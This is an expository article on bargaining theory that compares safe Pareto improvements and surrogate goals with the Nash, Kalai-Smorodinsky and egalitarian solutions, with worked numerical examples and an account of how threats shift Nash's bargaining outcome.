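# Safe Pareto improvements and bargaining solutions: how they relate under threat

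## The bargaining problem and the idea of a safe Pareto improvement

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a bargaining solution is a rule for dividing a gain that two parties can obtain only together. Given everything the parties could achieve jointly and what each would have without a deal, the rule picks one division. John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later proposed a prominent alternative. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a much newer idea, is a change in how the parties play out their dispute that leaves each of them at least as well off as the default play would have, whatever that play would have been. It does not pick a division. Both ideas concern parties who could gain from an agreement but may fail to reach one.

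### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. His examples were a single seller facing a single buyer, trade between two states, and wage talks between an employer and a union. In each case, both sides prefer many possible deals to no deal, but they disagree about which to choose. Nash reduced all such situations to a feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs the parties could reach together, and a disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they get if they reach no agreement.

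The payoffs are utilities, numbers that measure how much a person wants an outcome. Uncertain prospects also have utilities. If a person gets A with probability p and B otherwise, the utility of the prospect is p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B). In Nash's example, Mr. Smith will receive either a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin, so the utility of his prospect is the average of the utilities of the two cars.

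This requirement does not fix the zero or the unit of a utility scale. If a function u describes someone's preferences correctly, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The zero can therefore be chosen for convenience, and Nash set it at the disagreement point for both parties. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, did the same and pointed out that the units remain arbitrary. The theory gives no sense in which a payoff of 5 to one party is "as much as" a payoff of 5 to the other. A rule that weighs one party's gain against the other's has to deal with this, and bargaining solutions differ in how they do it.

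Nash also assumed that the feasible set is compact (bounded and including its own edge) and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). Convexity is a mild assumption, because two parties who could agree on either of two deals could also agree to toss a coin between them, and the expected result of the coin toss lies on the line between the two.

In Nash's numerical example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book that is worth 2 to him and 4 to Jack. Jack owns a pen that is worth 1 to him and 10 to Bill. If they swap these, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3, so the pair (8, 3) belongs to the feasible set. If they also swap Bill's bat for Jack's toy, the gains rise to (10, 4) (own calculations from Nash's table of values). This is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. An outcome is efficient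 when no Pareto improvement on it is feasible. The outcome (10, 4) is not efficient, because also swapping Bill's whip for Jack's knife would give Bill 4 more and leave Jack's gain unchanged.

A negotiation usually has many efficient outcomes, and moving from one to another always makes somebody worse off, so efficiency alone rarely settles it. Nash's paper gives conditions that single out one outcome. It also contains two idealisations that matter for what follows. Nash took it as reasonable that two rational people "would simply agree" to the rational bargain once theory had identified it. He also excluded threats by restricting himself to what he called the simpler case, in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

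### Why capable players collide

Game theorists use a normal-form game to describe parties who can hurt each other. It lists the players, each player's possible actions, and the payoffs from every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give an example in which melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Part of it lies within each country's established territory, and most of it was unclaimed until now. Each country can claim either the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can make the claim either by announcement or by sending its navy. A claim to the whole seaway reaches into the other country's territory, and if only one country makes such a claim, international outrage turns the outcome against it. With the payoffs that Sauerberg and Oesterheld chose, a country does better by announcing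 a claim to the disputed part than by claiming everything, whatever the other country does. An action that pays more than another against every possible choice of the other players strictly dominates it, and the usual assumption is that capable players never take the dominated action. Once the claims to the whole seaway drop out, this game remains (the first number is Country 1's payoff):

| | Country 2 announces | Country 2 sends its navy |
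|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Country 1 sends its navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Games with this structure are called Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each side does best if it stands firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way.

The standard tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only its own action. Chicken has two that involve no randomness. In one, Country 1 sends its navy and Country 2 makes an announcement. Country 1 would drop from 5 to 2 by switching, and Country 2 would drop from 0 to −10. The other equilibrium reverses the roles. In a third, each country sends its navy with probability 3/13, or about 23%. The navies then meet in roughly 5% of cases, and each country can expect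 about 1.5, less than the 2 it would get if both made announcements (own calculation).

So the theory offers three answers, and the players disagree about which is best. Suppose Country 1 expects to prevail and sends its navy, which is sensible in the equilibrium it prefers. Country 2 reasons the same way about its own preferred equilibrium and sends its navy too. They end up at war, though neither has made an error of logic. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) call this miscoordination, meaning that each player's strategy belongs to some efficient equilibrium but the strategies together do not form an equilibrium. They consider bargaining problems especially prone to it, and mention negotiations over climate change, nuclear proliferation and military disputes.

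Talking first would help the two countries if their interests coincided. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that when interests conflict, each side has incentives to misrepresent what it wants and intends, so each has reason to discount what it hears. In the seaway dispute, both countries would announce that their ships are about to sail. Even a sincere conversation could stall. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine that each country believes it would get close to 5 if the dispute ran its course. No joint plan in the full game yields more than 7 for the two together, so every plan would give at least one country less than it expects to get without one, and that country would reject it.

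Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which of several equilibria the players will reach, if they reach any. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call it "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". In their example, a friend who wants the best for both Alice and Bob must decide whether the two will play Chicken tomorrow or receive $5 each. The friend cannot tell which is better without a view on how they would play Chicken, and has no reliable way to form one. "Probably unsolvable" is a judgement rather than a theorem, and game theorists have proposed many selection rules. The case for SPIs depends only on the weaker claim that no rule is generally accepted, and that people who hand a dispute to their negotiators therefore often cannot put probabilities on the result.

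### Two countries and a desert

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce their remedy with another territorial dispute. Geologists have found oil in a desert between Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so arming strictly dominates not arming. If both make armed demands, they fight a devastating war.

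Each parliament appoints a commission to decide on its behalf, one under Alice and the other under Bob. By default, it tells the commission to make whatever demands the commission thinks best for the country, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. The commissions are delegates, a term that covers any representative, human or machine, that plays the game on a party's instructions. The delegates still face the same selection problem as any other players, so they may end up in the war even if both are brilliant strategists.

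If the parliaments could estimate how the default would turn out on average, they could agree on a lottery over peaceful outcomes that both prefer to that average. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments cannot or will not make this estimate, which is a large part of why they delegated. Instead, both parliaments can tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash of two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as the war would have been.

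The second half of the instruction keeps the delegates' behaviour unchanged, though it looks perverse because a clash without armies does little harm. A delegate who knew that a clash was harmless would have little reason to refrain. Both would then make demands, and a country that would have obtained the whole desert by default could end up with less in a stand-off. Under the full instruction, Alice and Bob face the same choice as before under different names, with the same stakes as far as their instructions are concerned. Nobody has to predict what they would have chosen. If Alice would have demanded and Bob refrained, Aliceland still gets the desert. If both would have refrained, both still refrain. If both would have demanded, they still do, but the countries have an unarmed stand-off instead of a war.

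The improvement is safe in the sense that it holds in each case, not merely on average. The guarantee assumes that the delegates ignore strictly dominated actions and that they play two games alike when the games differ only in labels and in the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions very weak. The guarantee also requires each parliament's instruction to be public, binding, and conditional on the other parliament giving the matching one, since otherwise a country could profit by sending its army against an unarmed neighbour.

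New instructions about what to value are only one way to get this effect. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties who would by default go to war over a territory tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead. Each party's chance of winning the lottery, and with it the territory, equals its chance of winning the war.

The idea began as a response to extortion. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center, a research organisation concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems. Tobias Baumann published the first account in a 2017 blog post and coined the term "surrogate goal" for a new goal that a party adopts so that threats are aimed at it. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, also by Baumann, describes a character who fears death threats and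 teaches herself to care strongly that nobody should create a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist would then threaten to make the sphere. She might still pay, but if she refused and he carried out the threat, nobody would die. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, independently considered a similar idea. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) is a short conference version of the paper that contains the desert example, and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) is the full journal version, with the same title. These papers extended the idea from a single target of threats to normal-form games in general and introduced the name "safe Pareto improvement".

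### A numerical example

Suppose two parties, A and B, can reach any pair of payoffs (a, b) with a + b ≤ 10 and b ≤ 6. If talks fail, they get (0, 0). For example, they might be dividing ten units of a resource, of which B can use at most six. If neither party accepts less than it would get without a deal, the relevant part of the feasible set is a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (4, 6) and (0, 6).

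The efficient outcomes form the straight edge from (4, 6) to (10, 0). The outcome (3, 6) is inefficient because A could gain one unit without B losing any. The sum a + b only describes the shape of the set and does not imply that A's and B's units are comparable. If one measured B's utility in units half as large, the limits would be a + b/2 ≤ 10 and b ≤ 12, and the situation would be the same (own calculations).

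The collision from Chicken can happen here too. Suppose A insists on 7 and B insists on 5. Each demand fits an efficient division, (7, 3) for A and (5, 5) for B, but together they add up to 12. If neither yields, both get nothing.

A bargaining solution would pick one point on the efficient frontier for A and B to accept. An SPI would leave their demands of 7 and 5 unchanged but replace (0, 0) with a less harmful outcome if they clash. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, argues that a main advantage of SPIs is that the parties need no shared notion of a fair deal, whereas the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions require them to coordinate on one. On this account, SPIs and bargaining solutions serve different purposes. Yet the parties still have to consent to an SPI, and they may rank the available SPIs differently, which begins to look like a bargaining problem again.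 This raises the question of how SPIs relate to bargaining solutions, including which assumptions they share and where one needs the other. It also raises the question of whether SPIs are themselves a way to bargain for parties who threaten each other.

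## How the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions divide a gain

Countless rules pick one division for every feasible set and disagreement point, including absurd ones such as "A always gets everything". Game theorists narrow these down with axioms, properties they think a reasonable rule should have. If only one rule satisfies every axiom on a list, anyone who accepts those axioms has to accept that rule.

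Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes two ways to interpret a bargaining rule. Nash meant his as a prediction of what rational bargainers would agree on, so his axioms should describe how negotiations turn out. A rule can also serve as an arbitrator's recommendation, in which case its axioms should describe what people would want from an arbitrator. The theorems are the same under both interpretations, but an objection to an axiom may succeed under only one of them.

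### Nash's axioms and the product rule

Nash's theorem rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the rule picks an efficient outcome. Nash's own version is slightly weaker and excludes an outcome only if both parties could do better.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two parties' payoffs leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, both parties get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: if one multiplies a party's utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them, the solution changes in the same way, so the actual deal stays the same.
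- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the outcome that the rule picked from the larger set, and the disagreement point stays where it was, the rule picks that outcome again.

Nash listed only three of these as conditions on the solution. His account of utility, in which the zero and units are arbitrary, already implied scale invariance. He explained symmetry as equality of bargaining skill. For IIA, he argued that if two rational people would settle on a certain bargain when choosing from a large set, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue any bargain outside a smaller set that still contains it. This promise would put them in the same position as two people who only ever had the smaller set, so those people should settle on the same bargain.

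Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Write d_A and d_B for the disagreement payoffs. Among the feasible outcomes that give each party at least its disagreement payoff, the Nash solution is the one that maximises

(a − d_A) × (b − d_B),

the product of the parties' gains. A move along the efficient frontier raises this product if it multiplies one party's gain by more than it divides the other's. In the running example, with disagreement at (0, 0), a move from (6.25, 3.75) to (5, 5) multiplies B's gain by 1.33 and divides A's by 1.25, so the product rises from about 23.4 to 25. Going further, to (4, 6), lowers it to 24. The Nash solution is (5, 5) (own calculations).

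Maximising the product of the gains does not always maximise their total. In Nash's barter example, the three swaps described earlier leave Bill with a gain of 14 and Jack with a gain of 4. In Nash's solution Bill also hands over his ball, which is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. The total gain falls from 18 to 17, but the product rises from 56 to 60 (own calculations from Nash's table of values).

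The proof that no other rule meets the conditions takes four steps. It follows Demuynck (2025), *Bargaining Solutions*, but uses a shorter argument for the second step. It excludes outcomes that either party would find worse than disagreement.

1. Shift both utility scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), and choose the units so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). Scale invariance permits this. In the running example, the new unit is five old ones for each party, and the limits become a + b ≤ 2 and b ≤ 1.2.
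2. Show that no feasible outcome now has a + b greater than 2. Suppose one did. Because the feasible set is convex, it would contain the whole line from (1, 1) to that outcome. A small step along the line leads to a point (1 + εp, 1 + εq), where ε is small and p + q is positive. The product there is 1 + ε(p + q) + ε²pq. For small enough ε the last term is negligible next to the middle one, so the product exceeds 1. But 1 was the largest product available, so no such outcome exists.
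3. Draw the triangle of all non-negative payoffs with a + b ≤ 2. By the previous step, it contains the entire feasible set. The triangle is symmetric, so symmetry requires equal payoffs, and efficiency requires that they add up to 2. Any rule that satisfies the axioms must therefore pick (1, 1) from the triangle.
4. The feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1). By IIA, the rule must pick (1, 1) from the feasible set as well. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into the outcome with the largest product.

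The product rule satisfies the axioms. Changing a party's units multiplies every product by the same number, so the same outcome still has the highest product. An outcome with the highest product in a large set also has the highest in any smaller set that contains it. Convexity allows only one such outcome, because a point halfway between two different outcomes with equal products would have a larger product than either. In a symmetric problem, this uniqueness means that the chosen outcome must give the parties equal payoffs.

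Kıbrıs notes that if symmetry is dropped, the remaining axioms lead to a family of weighted Nash rules rather than a single rule. These rules raise each party's gain to a power, its weight, before multiplying. Economists interpret the weights as bargaining power. With weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the running example yields (7, 3), the division behind A's demand of 7 in the collision described earlier. B's demand of 5 corresponds to equal weights (own calculations). The axioms do not determine the weights, so two parties who both accept the product rule can still disagree about how much bargaining power each has.

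### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

In the running example, the triangle in Nash's proof is the set a + b ≤ 10 without B's limit of six units. There, the two parties are in identical positions, so the solution divides the ten units equally, giving (5, 5). Restoring the limit removes only the outcomes that give B more than six units. These count as irrelevant under IIA because neither party would have settled on them, so the solution remains (5, 5).

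Many economists doubt that the outcomes ruled out by the limit are irrelevant. With the limit in place, A can still hope for ten but B can hope for at most six, which may weaken B's position even if nobody expected B to get more than six. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues more generally that a rule satisfying IIA must sometimes select the same outcome even when shrinking the feasible set has shifted the balance of bargaining power.

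In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced IIA with a monotonicity axiom, which requires that a party not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other party's highest attainable payoff stays the same. They proved that these four axioms also single out one rule, which Kıbrıs traces to Howard Raiffa's work in 1953.

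The Nash solution violates this. Suppose A and B discover a by-product of the resource, so that B can have 3 even when A takes its full 10. From there, A loses two units for each further unit B gets, until B reaches its limit at (4, 6). B can now get more than before at every payoff for A above 4, while the maximum payoffs are still 10 for A and 6 for B. Yet the Nash solution moves from (5, 5) to (8, 4), so B loses a unit even though its options have improved (own calculations).

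This happens because the rate of exchange along the frontier has changed. One more unit for A used to mean a loss of a whole unit for B and now means a loss of half a unit, so maximizing the product of their gains moves the solution in A's favor. A defender of Nash can call this sensible, since the parties are moving towards outcomes that have become easier to achieve. It is harder to explain to B, who might veto the discovery if given a say.

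Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule uses the ideal point, the pair made of each party's highest payoff given that the other gets at least its disagreement payoff. Write it as (e_A, e_B). The two parties can usually not reach it together. The rule picks the efficient outcome at which

(a − d_A) / (e_A − d_A) = (b − d_B) / (e_B − d_B),

so each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. On a graph, one draws a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and stops where the line leaves the feasible set. In the running example the ideal point is (10, 6), and the line consists of the points with b = 0.6a. It meets a + b = 10 where 1.6a = 10, which gives (6.25, 3.75). Each party gets 62.5% of its ideal payoff. After the discovery of the by-product, the solution moves to about (7.27, 4.36), and both parties benefit (own calculations).

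The uniqueness proof resembles Nash's but uses a smaller set inside the feasible set. Shifting and rescaling the utilities puts the disagreement point at (0, 0) and the ideal point at (1, 1). Every point on the line between them then has equal payoffs, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome is some point (x, x). The smaller set is the quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (x, x) and (0, 1). It is symmetric, and (x, x) is its only efficient outcome with equal payoffs, so any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry picks (x, x) from it. In the running example, the quadrilateral has corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (6.25, 3.75) and (0, 6) in the original units.

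The full feasible set contains this quadrilateral and has the same ideal point. The monotonicity axiom implies that neither party gets less than x when the rest of the set is added. Since (x, x) is efficient in the full set, neither can get more than x without the other getting less, so the rule must pick (x, x). The argument assumes that a party can always throw payoff away, so the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) are feasible. Demuynck shows that adding such wasteful outcomes to a set that lacks them does not affect the result.

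Nash's proof starts from a set that is too large and uses IIA to remove options, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky proof starts from a set that is too small and uses monotonicity to add them. Both theorems also assume efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, so for a person who accepts those three axioms, the choice between the solutions is a choice between IIA and monotonicity.

### The egalitarian solution

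A party can still lose under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule when the feasible set grows, because this may raise the other party's ideal payoff. For instance, if B's limit rises from six to ten, A's payoff falls from 6.25 to 5 (own calculation). Strong monotonicity also rules this out by requiring that no party lose from any expansion of the feasible set if the disagreement point stays fixed.

The rule that achieves this is the egalitarian solution, from Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. It picks the best feasible outcome at which

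a − d_A = b − d_B,

so that both parties gain equally. In the running example this is (5, 5), the same as the Nash solution. The by-product moves it to about (5.33, 5.33), and again both parties benefit (own calculations).

The proof follows the same plan as the one for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. With the disagreement point shifted to (0, 0), the egalitarian outcome is some (x, x). By symmetry and efficiency, any rule that satisfies the axioms picks (x, x) from the square with corners at (0, 0) and (x, x). Strong monotonicity then guarantees each party at least x in the full feasible set, so if (x, x) is efficient there, the rule must pick it. If it is not efficient, Kıbrıs enlarges the set slightly so that a nearby outcome with equal payoffs becomes efficient, then shrinks the enlargement toward zero.

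The egalitarian solution, however, is not scale invariant. If one again measures B's utility in units half as large, the Nash solution of the running example becomes (5, 10) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution becomes (6.25, 7.5), which are the same deals as before. The egalitarian solution becomes (6.67, 6.67), or (6.67, 3.33) in the old units, so the change of units alone reduces B's share by a third (own calculations).

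The egalitarian rule therefore makes sense only if A's gain can be compared with B's. The gains may be comparable if the payoffs are amounts of money and both parties value money in the same way. If A is a company that cares about profit and B is a town that cares about clean air, somebody has to decide how much clean air is worth a dollar of profit, and the rule's result depends on that decision.

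The solution can also waste part of the gain. Suppose B could use only four units. The solution then equalizes gains at (4, 4), although A could have 6 without reducing B's gain. Kıbrıs therefore says that the solution generally satisfies only the weaker form of efficiency that Nash used.

### Why B's limit matters to one solution

When B can use all ten units, the three solutions agree. They come apart as the limit falls (own calculations, each with disagreement at (0, 0)):

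| Most that B can use | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 8 | 5, 5 | 5.56, 4.44 | 5, 5 |
| 6 | 5, 5 | 6.25, 3.75 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | 6, 4 | 7.14, 2.86 | 4, 4 |

The Nash solution depends only on the shape of the frontier near the solution. A limit of eight or six removes only outcomes away from (5, 5), so it has no effect. A limit of four removes (5, 5), and the solution moves to the new corner, where the product of the gains is highest. The egalitarian solution is the point where the line of equal gains leaves the feasible set, so a limit above five does not change it either.

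The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also depends on the far ends of the frontier, because they determine the ideal point. Lowering the limit from ten to six cuts B's maximum possible gain by 40% and leaves A's unchanged, so the line towards the ideal point tilts in A's favour. B therefore receives less, even though it would not have received any of the removed outcomes anyway.

Whether B's smaller capacity should reduce its share depends partly on whether a bargaining solution is read as a recommendation or a prediction. An arbitrator might consider the smaller capacity a good reason to give B less. A prediction that B will get less needs support from an account of how the parties bargain, and game theory offers some support both for and against it.

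### Procedures that lead to each solution

The Nash program, begun by Nash in 1953, is the search for games in which self-interested players reach the outcome that a bargaining solution prescribes. In Nash's own candidate, the demand game, each party names a payoff. The parties get what they named if the two demands are compatible, and their disagreement payoffs otherwise. In the running example, (7, 3), (5, 5) and every other efficient division are equilibria of this game, since asking for more would cause a breakdown and asking for less would lower that party's own payoff (own calculation). Nash obtained his solution by making the breakdown uncertain and then letting the uncertainty shrink to zero.

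Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) models bargaining as a series of alternating offers. One player proposes a division of a pie of size 1. The other accepts, which ends the game, or rejects and makes the next proposal. Delay must make the players worse off, or they would have no reason to settle. In one version, a share s received one round later is worth only δs now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and a patient player has a δ close to 1.

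A responder should accept any offer that is at least as good as waiting one round and proposing. Let x be the share that Player 1 keeps when proposing and y the share that Player 2 keeps when proposing. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other accept, so 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

the formula in MIT's *Lecture 15* (2005). The players agree in the first round, and this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only one in which no player relies on a threat that it would not carry out when the time came. If both have a discount factor of 0.9 and the pie consists of ten units, the first proposer gets 5.26. At 0.99 the figure is 5.03, and it approaches 5 as the players become more patient (own calculations).

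*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected this game to Nash's rule in general. It analysed one version in which impatience drives the players to settle and another in which each rejection risks ending the talks for good. Each version has a single perfect equilibrium, whose outcome approaches the Nash solution as the impatience or the risk becomes negligible. The result holds only if the utilities and the disagreement point match the parties' reason for settling.

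Alternating offers also give IIA some support as a prediction, because patient parties are unaffected by options that neither would propose. With discount factors of 0.9, B never asks for more than 5.26 of the ten units, so a limit of six does not change the equilibrium. The limit would matter only if the discount factors fell below two thirds (own calculations).

The support depends, however, on how delay reduces the players' payoffs. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount each round rather than a proportion of their share. If Player 1 loses less per round than Player 2, Player 1 gets the entire pie in the only equilibrium, however small the difference.

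Other procedures lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Kıbrıs cites Hervé Moulin, who in 1984 designed a game whose equilibrium outcome matches that solution in every bargaining problem. *Nash Demand Game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* varies the demand game so that the range of possible outcomes depends on a fixed probability of breakdown, and finds that the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome is the most robust equilibrium. Strategic analysis therefore does not settle the choice between the two solutions, but shifts the dispute from axioms to which procedure the parties will use. A party that expects to do better under one procedure has a reason to insist on it.

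### What the solutions take as given

All three rules assume that the parties know the feasible set. This is a demanding assumption because the set consists of utilities rather than physical goods. Each party has to know how the other feels about every possible deal, including the other's attitude to risk.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions need more information than how each party ranks the deals. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 theorem by Lloyd Shapley that any two-party rule using only these rankings must either make one party a dictator or always pick disagreement. Both solutions depend only on payoffs, so two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point get the same solution, even if one concerns a pay rise and the other a border.

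When utilities are private information, the parties have a reason to lie about them. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If both are risk-neutral, with payoffs of 1 − t for the Union and t for the candidate, all three solutions set t at one half. If the candidate is risk-averse, with a payoff of √t, the Nash solution lowers the tariff to one third and the other two lower it to about 0.38, so the candidate would do better to hide its risk aversion. For the Nash rule, Kıbrıs cites a result by Crawford and Varian (1979) that each party does best by pretending to be as risk-tolerant as possible, whatever the other party declares.

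The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also rewards a party for exaggerating how much it could use. In the running example, B could claim that it can use all ten units. If A believed this, B would receive 5 units instead of 3.75, and it can in fact use all 5 (own calculation). The same lie would gain B nothing under the Nash or egalitarian rule.

The disagreement point must also be known and fixed. Every proof above began by shifting utilities to put it at (0, 0), and every formula measures gains from it. Because an agreement needs both parties' consent, either party can cause disagreement alone. If a party can also influence how bad disagreement would be for the other, it can influence the division, which is why Nash's exclusion of harm without consent matters.

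Finally, the parties have to accept the same axioms. Kıbrıs stresses that an axiom can suit one kind of negotiation and not another, so two reasonable people can defend different lists. They may also choose their lists with the result in mind. In the running example, A does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B under the Nash solution. Eric van Damme proposed a procedure in 1986 for bargainers who each name their own rule, but without one, an appeal to fairness can end like any other clash of demands. If A invokes monotonicity and holds out for 6.25 units while B invokes IIA and holds out for 5, their demands add up to 11.25 units when only ten are available.

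## How threats change the division

Because the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions measure gains from the disagreement point, a party that can make disagreement worse for the other can get a better deal without offering anything in return. Suppose that in the running example A can cut off supplies that B needs, which would lower A's payoff by one unit and B's by four. If A commits to doing this whenever talks fail, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −4), while the possible deals stay the same.

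Any deal now also spares A a loss of 1 and B a loss of 4, so the gains over disagreement add up to 15 instead of 10. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which for a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each party gains 7.5, so the Nash solution moves from (5, 5) to (6.5, 3.5). The egalitarian solution moves to the same point (own calculations).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves further, from (6.25, 3.75) to (8, 2). The feasible set contains every pair with a + b ≤ 10 and b ≤ 6, including pairs in which B ends up below zero because it hands over something of its own on top of the ten units. B would now accept anything down to −4, so A can get at most 14, while B can still get at most 6. Measured from the disagreement point, their largest possible gains are 15 and 10. The solution divides the 15 units of joint gain in that ratio, so A gains 9 and B gains 6 (own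 calculations).

Under the Nash solution, A gains (h − c)/2 by making a threat that would lower A's payoff by c and B's by h if carried out. A therefore gains whenever the threat would hurt B more than A, and the gain has no upper limit. If A could inflict a loss of 100 on B while losing only one unit itself, the Nash solution would be (54.5, −44.5), so B would give A all ten units plus another 44.5 to avoid the loss (own calculations). These figures assume transferable payoffs, meaning that each unit B gives up becomes one unit for A. Money payments come close to this if both parties value money in the same way.

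### Nash's model of threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, dropped his earlier exclusion of harm without consent and considered two people who can discuss their situation, make enforceable agreements, and threaten each other. The model has three steps:

1. Each party commits to a threat, which is the action it will take if talks fail.
2. The parties learn each other's threats.
3. They play the demand game described earlier, and carry out their threats if their demands are incompatible.

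Nash argued that the parties will reach the Nash solution for the disagreement point that their threats create. In an early version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) announced two derivations of this result, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation.

To choose a threat, a party has to work out how each possible disagreement point would affect the deal. Let T be the largest total that the parties can reach together. With transferable payoffs, the Nash solution gives both parties the same gain, so a − d_A = b − d_B. Combining this with a + b = T gives

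a = ½ [T + (d_A − d_B)] and b = ½ [T − (d_A − d_B)].

The division depends only on the difference between the disagreement payoffs, d_A − d_B. A wants to maximise this difference and B wants to minimise it, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game. Every finite zero-sum game has a value, which is the average result each side can guarantee if it can randomise. If the value of this game is v, A receives (T + v)/2 and B receives (T − v)/2.

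Suppose that B can also threaten. B can commit to an act of retaliation that would cost it 2 units and A 3. The table shows what would happen if talks failed and which deal the Nash solution would pick (own calculations):

| | B holds back | B retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | failure (0, 0), deal (5, 5) | failure (−3, −2), deal (4.5, 5.5) |
| **A strikes** | failure (−1, −4), deal (6.5, 3.5) | failure (−4, −6), deal (6, 4) |

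Committing to strike raises A's share of the deal by 1.5 units whatever B does, and committing to retaliate raises B's share by half a unit whatever A does, so both commit. The disagreement payoffs are then −4 for A and −6 for B, a difference of 2 in A's favor, and the deal is (6, 4). B does worse than it would if neither side could threaten, but better than if it left A's threat unanswered. If talks failed, each party would now lose ten units compared with the deal, twice as much as without the threats.

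Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that this result does not depend on Nash's approach. They divide every game with side payments into two games. In the team game, both parties receive the average of their payoffs, so they have the same interests. In the zero-sum game, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. The solution is the best result of the team game plus the value of the zero-sum game. In the example, the team game is worth 5 to each party and the zero-sum game is worth 1 to A and −1 to B, so the solution is again (6, 4). Kalai and Kalai point out that the solutions proposed by Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten coincide if the parties can make side payments. In that case, replacing Nash's solution with one of the others does not remove the advantage that threats give.

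The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would also give (6, 4) if B could use any amount of the resource. But because B can use only six units, retaliating against A's threat moves the solution from (8, 2) to (8.5, 1.5). Retaliation lowers A's disagreement payoff by 3, but the most B can hope for stays at six units. It also lowers B's own disagreement payoff by 2, which raises the most A can hope for from 14 to 16. Under this rule, B does better to accept 2 units without retaliating (own calculations).

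When payoffs are not transferable one for one, harm is weighted by the rate at which the parties can trade payoffs near the solution. If B must give up one unit for A to gain half a unit, harm to B counts half as much in A's choice of threat. The threat stage is still a pure conflict of interest, because any move along the efficient frontier makes one party better off and the other worse off.

### Why nobody carries out the threats

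Both parties in Nash's model commit to harmful acts that they never carry out. Each knows the other's threat before naming a demand, and both can work out the Nash solution. A can have 6 instead of −4 and B can have 4 instead of −6, so neither has a reason to let the talks fail. The threats change the division but not the efficiency of the deal.

This requires commitments that bind even when a party would do better to break them. If talks failed, A would save 1 unit by not striking, and B would save 2 units by not retaliating. If each expected the other to back down, both would bargain as if the disagreement point were still (0, 0). Nash therefore assumed that something compels the parties to carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend the analysis to parties who interact repeatedly and can sign contracts,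 and find enforcement "much less problematic" there than in Nash's one-off setting.

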